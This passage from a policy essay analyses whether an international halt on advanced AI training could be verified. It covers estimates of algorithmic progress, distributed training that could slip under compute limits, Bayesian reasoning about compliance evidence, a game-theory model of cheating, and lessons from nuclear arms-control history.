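Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The team estimated k by comparing smaller and larger models that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the estimate of k came from only 12 models in three families. Two families implied a factor of 4 or 5 and the third a factor of 20, and the full range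 was 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), appeared the same month and gives the highest estimate. Scher chose a series of scores on a widely used index and, for each score, drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and by 57 on a weighted average, which he rounds to 60. Some lines included very few models, and one implied a factor of 30,000.

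Scher used to accept the factor of 3 too, but his overall guess is now 20, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. One of his comparisons is between two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The second took about a tenth of the compute and did better on tests, equivalent to a factor of about 40 a year.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates cover different stages of training. The 2024 figure leaves out everything after pre-training, including the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason through a problem before answering. That step alone brought a roughly tenfold gain on some tests, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

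Scher also differs from the other two in measuring how quickly developers can match an ability that another model has already shown. These developers know the ability is achievable, and they can train on the first model's answers. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, a small model kept 97% of a larger one's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the models they could identify as trained this way.

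A critic commenting on the full version of Scher's post argued that it overestimates the speed of catching up. Newer models are more likely to suit the tests because their developers had the tests in mind, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute for each answer. The critic still agreed that a factor of 3 is too low for catching up.

The result also depends on the target score that researchers choose. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that growth in compute explains most of the improvement when the target is easy, whereas better methods seem to explain nearly all of it when the target is hard. The size of the training run matters too. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that for a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20 in ten years. Epoch AI calculates from their results that at 10^23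 FLOP, the reduction was a factor of about 2.2 every year. A rate measured on large models may therefore be too high for a group with 16 chips.

Epoch AI's essay puts the true factor at about 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, but describes the evidence as poor. The factor that matters for a halt depends on the violator's goal. A violator who only wants the abilities of today's open-weight models can download one without a training run. Going further takes more than copying an existing model, so the factor of 6 is probably a better guide to that danger than the factor of 60.

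### How soon a fixed limit fails

Suppose a capability needs 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's upper limit, on the first day of the halt. A 100-fold reduction in the compute it needs would bring it down to the monitoring line of 10^22 FLOP. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, this takes ln 100 ÷ ln r years. The table also shows how long a capability that needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take to fall to the upper limit.

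| Annual factor | From 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | From 5 × 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | From 10^24 to 10^22 if progress is ten times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 5.7 years | 42 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 3.5 years | 26 years |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 2.2 years | 17 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 11 years |

Under the draft treaty, nobody has to report a training run below 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors don't check whether it uses approved methods. Sixteen H100s could complete a run just under that threshold in about a week with 8-bit arithmetic. The treaty leaves a margin for progress by setting its upper limit at about a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, which was near the leading models in August 2025. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, that margin would be gone in a year.

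A limit on compute alone would also let much of AI progress continue. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a halt would stop that growth. But Ho and colleagues estimate that, on their scale, leading models would still have gained about 0.3 points a year without that growth, compared with 0.55 points in total. On those figures, capping compute while leaving research free would prevent slightly less than half of the progress.

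The last column of the table shows what a fairly successful research ban might achieve. It assumes that an improvement that used to take one year takes ten. Progress then slows from a factor of 3 a year to about 12% a year, and the monitoring line lasts for decades.

This assumption could easily be too optimistic. It matches the upper end of Scher's guess that a ban would leave 1% to 10% of the research effort, but only if a tenth of the effort produces a tenth of the progress. If progress were proportional to the square root of effort, about a third of the progress would remain, and the 42 years would shrink to 13. AI systems could replace some of the missing researchers. Methods that companies have kept secret could also leak, which would reduce the compute others need without any new research.

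Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. If progress otherwise ran at a tenth of the threefold rate, one such discovery would use up 18 of the 42 years at once. A different kind of AI that needed far less compute could make the limits useless.

However, capping the size of training runs would itself slow progress if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest gains appear mainly in large runs.

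### Training across many sites

A violator could also spread a training run over several sites, each with too few chips to attract attention. Slow connections used to make this impractical, because the sites had to exchange corrections to the model's weights after every step. For a model with 12 billion weights, at two bytes each, each step requires sending 24 GB, which takes about 38 seconds at 5 gigabits per second. If the calculation takes one second, the chips spend 97% of their time waiting.

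A method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", reduces the waiting by making the exchanges rarer:

1. Every site receives the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. A program averages the changes that the sites have made to their copies.
4. It uses the average to update the shared model, sends this to every site, and the cycle begins again.

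The table shows the effect in the same example.

| Steps between exchanges | Time calculating | Time sending | Share of time spent calculating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 38 seconds | 3% |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 38 seconds | 72% |
| 500 | 500 seconds | 38 seconds | 93% |

However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them is cruder than combining corrections at every step. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as DiLoCo's central weakness, but also cites results in which the method matched ordinary training with the same compute.

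*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) introduced a version that handles failures better. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), researchers used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, connected by ordinary internet links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The method needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training, and the model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data centre. The sites could use different generations of chips, and if one failed, the run lost only that site's latest contribution. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes another variant, which further reduces waiting because the sites don't all have to agree on exactly the same model at each exchange.

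A model with 12 billion weights is small by current standards, since the largest open-weight models have more than a trillion. But it would pass the draft treaty's monitoring line after training on about 140 billion tokens, which is not much for a modern model. It would reach the upper limit after about 14 trillion. The experiment is therefore good evidence that distributed training works at the sizes the draft treaty would monitor, but much weaker evidence about training a leading model across hundreds of sites, where more copies could drift apart and more connections could fail.

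### What this does to a limit on cluster size

A run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days takes about 320 H100s, or 20 groups of 16. Each group would be small enough to escape monitoring under the draft treaty. If distributed training wasted half the computation, a violator would need 40 groups. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 groups even without waste, and somebody would very probably notice one of them. Distributed training is therefore a much greater threat to the draft treaty's low limits than to a limit on the largest runs.

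Memory also limits small sites. In basic DiLoCo, every site must hold the whole model, so a site with 16 H100s can train a model with at most 80 billion weights at the usual 16 bytes per weight. Better algorithms would relax both limits. If algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 6 per year, the same capability would take about 53 H100s, or four groups, after one year.

Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem by defining a cluster to include chips in the same place, chips in machines with a total bandwidth above 25 gigabits per second between them, and chips linked to work on the same task. Twenty linked groups would count as one illegal cluster. But the experiment in the four American regions used links much slower than 25 gigabits per second, so the bandwidth rule might not catch a similar run. Inspectors would then have to show that the chips were working together, but they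 would have no instruments at sites too small to be monitored.

Sales records would offer a better chance of tracing the chips. The draft treaty asks governments only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of chips that are not part of a large cluster. It leaves out a stricter option, registering every chip and every sale above one H100-equivalent, on the expectation that few such chips would be missing once the larger clusters were registered. If 20 small groups of chips can work as one cluster, the case for the stricter register is stronger.

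### Lowering the limits

The most direct response to algorithmic progress is to lower the limits. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could do this immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block that approval.

The table shows how far the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to stay equally strict.

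| Annual factor | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years, if progress is ten times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 4.0 |

Without a research ban, the limit would reach the level of ordinary computers within a few years. Few individuals own 16 H100s, but one H100 cost about $30,000 in 2025, which many university departments and small companies can afford. A limit of 0.6 H100s would cover a home computer with a few high-end graphics cards. Inspectors would then have to deal with gamers, film studios and scientists who have never trained a language model. Scher and colleagues conclude that, at a factor of 3, "any non-draconian verification regime would only be able to survive a few years".

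Barnett and colleagues' possible measures include limiting sales of home computers and gaming chips and requiring monitoring of some hardware. They rate the technology's readiness for this as "low". They hope to exempt consumer computers, but say this may not be possible if sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous work comes to need very little compute.

The authority would also have to decide how far to lower the limits without knowing the rate of progress. After two years, progress by a factor of 3 a year would call for a limit of about two H100s, and a factor of 16 a year for a limit well below a tenth of one. Assuming too low a factor would give violators more room to work below the limit, while assuming too high a factor would subject many harmless machines to inspection.

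The draft treaty sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the halt, because a violator who starts with a capable model needs less additional compute. This limit would weaken in the same way. At a factor of 3, work that now needs 10^23 FLOP would fall below the monitoring line in about two years.

### Testing what models can do

To adjust the limits sensibly, the authority would need to know whether methods were still improving despite the ban. Under the draft treaty, evaluators would test models from the monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Using the formula C = k ln F + b, where C is a model's score and F is its training compute, they could subtract the effect of compute and see whether the remainder, b, was rising. If the ban worked, b should stay almost flat.

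A large breakthrough should be visible in such a test. With k at 0.168, a tenfold gain in efficiency would raise b by 0.39, about two thirds of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But a gain of 12% a year would raise b by only about 0.02, so evaluators would need years of results to distinguish it from noise.

Ho and colleagues used simulated test scores to measure how soon a similar method would detect a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress. Under realistic conditions, it took two to three months. But when the simulated progress had not sped up, the method still indicated an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The team therefore recommends using it only to decide when to investigate further. Detection would be easier during a halt because any sustained rise would be suspicious, but evaluators would have fewer new models to compare.

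Developers could also raise a score legally by using better data or preparing a model for the test, and a secret project would not submit its models for testing. The tests could therefore detect forbidden methods only after someone had used them in a declared run or a published model.

Governments could instead define the limit by capability, which would not weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues would prefer this, but say that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A developer might therefore learn that a model was illegal only after training it. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of capability thresholds "medium" and that of compute thresholds "high". A practical rule could use compute to decide who may start a training run and capability tests to decide whether the resulting model may stay in use.

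### Restricting the research itself

The draft treaty would ban research on methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for training, on more efficient AI chips, and on distributed training that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. If inspectors could detect most of this research, the limits could stay high enough to exempt ordinary computers. But DiLoCo, a distributed training method, is already published, so a ban could only slow further improvements.

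Distributed training also has many legitimate uses. DiLoCo grew out of federated learning, in which many devices jointly train a model without sending their private data to a central computer. With distributed training, a company can keep a run going when one data centre fails, or use spare chips in several places. Countries with few chips could pool them without sending sensitive data abroad.

A narrow ban could exempt small or specialised models, as the draft treaty does for medical research and other specific applications. But a better way for sites to exchange results might work equally well for a hospital network and a forbidden general-purpose model. If, to protect the hospital network's work, governments allowed such improvements, they would have to compensate by tracking more chips or lowering the cluster limit sooner.

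## Deciding whether the evidence of compliance is enough

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. They disagreed over how many suspicious tremors each could investigate on the other's territory per year. The Soviet Union offered three inspections and the United States asked for seven. Seismic instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some doubt would have remained with either number. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

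An invented example shows how much doubt three or seven inspections a year would leave. Suppose instruments recorded 100 suspicious tremors in a year, and ten were secret tests. Inspectors who picked three tremors at random would have a 27% chance of visiting at least one test site. With seven, they would have a 53% chance. If only one tremor was a test, the chances would be 3% and 7%. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but a government that could not tolerate a single secret test would have rejected both three and seven inspections as too few.

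The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) contains a letter in which President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, reminded the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the West had already come down from about 20 inspections to seven. They wrote that the remaining gap reflected "two different lines of reasoning". In Washington's view, each extra visit reduced the chance of missing a test. Khrushchev often said that three visits were enough and that any more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

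Both sides also remembered an earlier halt to nuclear testing that had no agreed inspections. It began in 1958 and lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, as CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts. During the halt, American officials worried that the Soviets were testing in secret.

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The negotiators then banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which removed the need for on-site visits, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States went on testing underground. An AI agreement could similarly limit large training runs and leave small-scale research alone. It would be much easier to verify than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but it would allow the algorithmic progress that the draft is meant to stop.

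### How much a quiet year proves

A government can't prove that a rival has no secret AI project, but it can estimate how likely one is and revise the estimate as evidence arrives. Suppose it initially puts the probability at 10%. Suppose also that its checks have an 80% chance of detecting a real project within a year, and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if there is no project.

Imagine 1,000 rivals in this position. One hundred have a secret project, and the checks detect 80 of them and miss 20. The other 900 are honest, but 45 of them set off a false alarm and 855 do not. The government's suspicion after a year would therefore be:

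No alarm: 20 ÷ (20 + 855) = 2.3%

Alarm: 80 ÷ (80 + 45) = 64%

Even after an alarm, there is more than a one in three chance that the rival is honest. The result also depends heavily on the suspicion at the start:

| Suspicion at the start | After a quiet year | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 50% | 17% | 94% |

Two governments could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a third country was cheating. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to each assume the other is hiding some chips, so the bottom row may be the most realistic for those two countries.

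So far we have assumed that the 80% chance of detection is reliable. Suppose it comes from four separate checks, such as satellite pictures, chip records, electricity data and informants, each with a one in three chance of finding a project. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is (2/3)^4, or about 20%, which leaves an 80% chance of detection. But if they always fail together, the chance of detection is only 33%, the same as with a single check.

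Perhaps more realistically, the checks usually work independently, but some projects can defeat all of them, for example by using a guarded military site with its own power and unregistered chips. The second row of the table covers the case where 30% of secret projects are like this and look exactly like honest behaviour to the inspectors.

| How the checks fail | After one quiet year | After five quiet years | After an alarm in the first year |
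|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.3% | Below 0.01% | 64% |
| 30% of projects defeat every check | 4.7% | 3.2% | 56% |
| Always together | 7.2% | 1.9% | 43% |

In the second row, suspicion soon stops falling and stays above 3%, no matter how many years the checks find nothing, because repeating the same checks can't reveal a project that all of them miss. Adding a different kind of check, such as interviews with people who might know of the project, would help more.

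Whether 2% or 3% is acceptable depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If a government thinks ignoring a real project would be 20 times as harmful as punishing an honest rival, it should act once its suspicion passes 1 in 21, or about 5%. A quiet year would then be reassuring enough. If it thinks ignoring a project would be 100 times as harmful, its limit is about 1%, and the checks in the second row could never satisfy it. Someone who expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction would set the limit lower still, although they would also consider wrongly ending the halt very harmful.

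### Detection in time for a response

A check is useful only if it detects a violation early enough for governments to confirm it and respond within the breakout time, which ends when the violator gets the forbidden result.

If the chance of an alarm is the same each day until one occurs, an 80% chance of detection within a year means only a 33% chance within 90 days, the time 160,000 H100s would need for a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If governments then needed 30 days to respond, the alarm would have to come within the first 60 days to stop the run before it finished, and the chance of that is 23%. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, with about a 1% chance of an alarm in that time.

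Inspectors have the best chance of catching a hidden project before training starts, while the violator is collecting chips or building the site. At a declared data centre the chips are already in place, so checks have to catch a violation within days. Power meters and samples of logged work might do that, if they perform as well as they have in simulations and small tests.

Late discovery may be of little use because the violator can copy the finished model within minutes. Daley writes that a system that detects a training run only after the model has been copied gives governments information but no warning.

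### Gan's model of a shrinking window

The time available to respond to cheating can also shrink while both sides comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Their chip stocks keep growing, and total compute doubles every six months, so a country that starts cheating later has more compute to cheat with. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles research speed.

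A follower that cheats can advance through its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done. Learning from the leader becomes less useful as the gap closes. In the simplest version of the model, the follower draws level with a leader that has stopped after T months:

T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and u is the follower's progress from this learning at the start, divided by its progress from its own research. If δ is 0.132 and u is 3.9, T is 12 months, twice the original lead. Gan fitted the model to this 12-month figure, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

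In the full model, which adds growing compute, a follower that starts cheating on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, but one that starts two years later needs less than six months.

Gan then asks whether both countries would accept the monitoring needed to prevent this. He gives each country a score of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If the other side detects cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both score 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of detection, p, satisfies:

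3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p = 2.5, so p = 0.7 ÷ 2.2 = 32%

A surprisingly low chance of detection, 32%, is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which by Gan's numbers would cost far more than either country gains from the agreement.

As the response time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same 32% chance, and monitoring becomes more expensive. The last column below shows each country's score after subtracting the cost of monitoring. Once that score drops below 1.0, both countries would rather race.

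| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Score from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Changing the assumptions moves this date considerably:

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement is worthwhile |
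|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The response takes one month | 14.8 |
| The response takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worthwhile |

The last row is troubling for the United States and China if their compute becomes more equal, because a follower with the leader's compute would catch up in 4.4 months. Gan finds that halving the cost of monitoring would allow even this agreement to start.

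These dates are not forecasts. Gan says that some of the values behind the scores are not based on evidence. His model has no false alarms, so no honest country is accused, and it assumes that monitoring costs money but exposes no secrets. He also leaves out renegotiation and the possibility that companies would buy fewer chips during a pause.

He also counts a violation as successful if the follower overtakes the paused leader, which is debatable because in his simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. If only the final result matters, that violation would have achieved little. The leader's threat to restart may not be believable either. Under the scenario's estimate of an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart, so the agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

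The model's most useful result is that, more generally, the visible gap between two countries can stay the same while growing stocks of chips reduce the time left to react. Gan assumes that methods don't improve during an honest pause, so leaks or secret algorithm research would shorten that time further.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

The loss of secrets, which Gan leaves out, may matter more than the cost of monitoring. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this loss is the main obstacle to arms control. A deal needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but inspectors may also learn things that would help their government win a war or an arms race. Suppose deterrence requires a 60% chance of detecting a violation, but a country can safely allow only enough access for a 45% chance. Then no inspection plan will satisfy both sides, even if both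 would prefer a deal to an arms race.

They support this with several historical cases, including Iraq's. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him, and he had reason to, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

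Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them, so no inspections were necessary. To check an air force, inspectors would have needed access to factories and military stocks. Britain refused to give that access, partly because it wanted to hide how dangerously low its stocks were.

Negotiators can sometimes agree on limited inspections that still provide enough evidence. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed continuous monitoring at only one Soviet missile factory, using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the site without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviets could still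 have hidden some violations, but the United States judged the remaining doubt acceptable.

Counting AI chips is somewhat like counting battleships, except that inspectors have to enter the building. Network taps that reveal only hashes are meant to work something like the missile sensor. Reading a company's code is closer to the inspections that Britain refused.

Coe and Vaynman's theory may be too optimistic about a ban on research. In their model, a state with no secrets to protect can always allow enough access to make detection certain, so a deal is possible however tempting it is to cheat. But even with unlimited access, AI inspectors might not recognise a forbidden method, or the researchers might never have written it down.

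Daley adds that these problems can make each other worse. A country that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. During the test-ban debates, for example, opponents stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions, and each side chose the ones that suited it.

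AI could intensify this cycle, because a more powerful monitoring system might make a country less willing to accept monitoring. A program that searches harmless-looking reports for signs of forbidden training might also work out from them how fast a laboratory is running experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. Governments could store the reports and analyse them again with better AI years later.

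Daley proposes testing the instruments before negotiators commit to positions. Experts from both sides would agree on assumptions about cheating, then measure what each instrument detects and what else it reveals. Scientists took two decades to do this for nuclear tests, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles. Joint tests would make it harder to exaggerate a weakness, but they could not settle how much doubt a government should accept.

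### From an anomaly to a response

An alarm usually starts as an anomaly, meaning a result that doesn't match the declaration, such as a missing chip or an unexplained rise in power use. No existing agreement sets out how to respond to such anomalies in AI. The steps below combine Daley's brief suggestions with procedures from the draft treaty and other arms control agreements.

| Step | What governments and inspectors do | Main risk |
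|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Check the instrument and compare other records | A fault looks like cheating |
| Clarification | Ask the state for an explanation, logs or a repeated computation | A violator gains time to destroy evidence |
| Inspection | Visit the site and question staff | The state refuses or delays |
| Judgement | Decide whether there was a violation and how serious it was | Governments disagree about the same facts |
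| Response | Increase inspections, restrict trade, impose sanctions or restart their own programmes | The response comes too late or punishes an honest state |

An inspection that finds nothing may not restore confidence. Suppose an alarm has raised suspicion of a prohibited project from 10% to 64%, and an inspection has a 70% chance of finding such a project if it exists. If the inspection finds nothing, suspicion falls only to 35%. A second inspection that also found nothing would lower it to 14%, provided it wasn't prone to miss a project for the same reason as the first.

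A refusal is also evidence, but Iraq's case shows that its strength depends on what else the state might be protecting. Suppose 80% of guilty states would refuse an inspection. If only 5% of honest states would also refuse, a refusal raises the probability of guilt from 64% to 97%. If 40% of honest states would refuse because they want to protect military or commercial secrets, the probability rises only to 78%. A refusal is therefore more informative when the inspection would expose fewer secrets.

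With a 5% annual false-alarm rate, an honest country has a 40% chance of causing at least one alarm in ten years, so automatic punishment would be dangerous. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make agreements harder to sustain, because complying no longer protects a country from punishment. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach, how to challenge a finding quickly, and how consequences will escalate. Early steps could include extra inspections or the suspension of market access.

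Responding to a violation by one of the two leading powers would be harder. Since either one can block a challenge inspection under the draft treaty, the other would probably have to act alone. Gan's response, restarting AI development, would end the halt for both. To restart quickly, a government would have to keep its researchers and computers ready, which would shorten its breakout time and worry its rival.

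### The dispute over feasibility

Choussat and Khoja, who propose whole-lab inspection, argue that human inspectors could begin now without new technology. Their argument is most convincing for known companies and large data centres. However, whole-lab inspection exposes the most secrets and does little to find a small hidden project. A government that accepts it should expect to be moderately confident about declared sites and much less confident about the rest of the country.

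Governments could wait for better hardware, which might report violations without revealing much else, although nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state. Secure chips would take years to develop and install, and the current hardware pilots are far smaller than a treaty would require. Waiting also has a drawback, because chips spread and methods improve in the meantime. Governments could instead start with human inspectors and add instruments as they prove reliable, but the first years would then be the most intrusive.

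Others think the remaining doubt will defeat any agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This objection is strong against a ban on research but weaker against limits on chips, which inspectors can count. Governments also sometimes accept checks they know are imperfect, as they did in the 1987 missile treaty. However, they may be less willing if they believe a single undetected violation could give a rival a permanent advantage.

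It might be simpler to stop making AI chips, as in the moratorium that Barnett and colleagues describe. This would be comparatively easy to verify and would also remove the growth in compute that shortens the response time in Gan's model.

But companies and hospitals that need more computing power for permitted uses would have to do without it. Research into better algorithms could also continue, and existing chips could still be used for training. The warship treaties had a similar weakness. They held for more than a decade and reduced spending on large warships, but the great powers continued to build up other forces.
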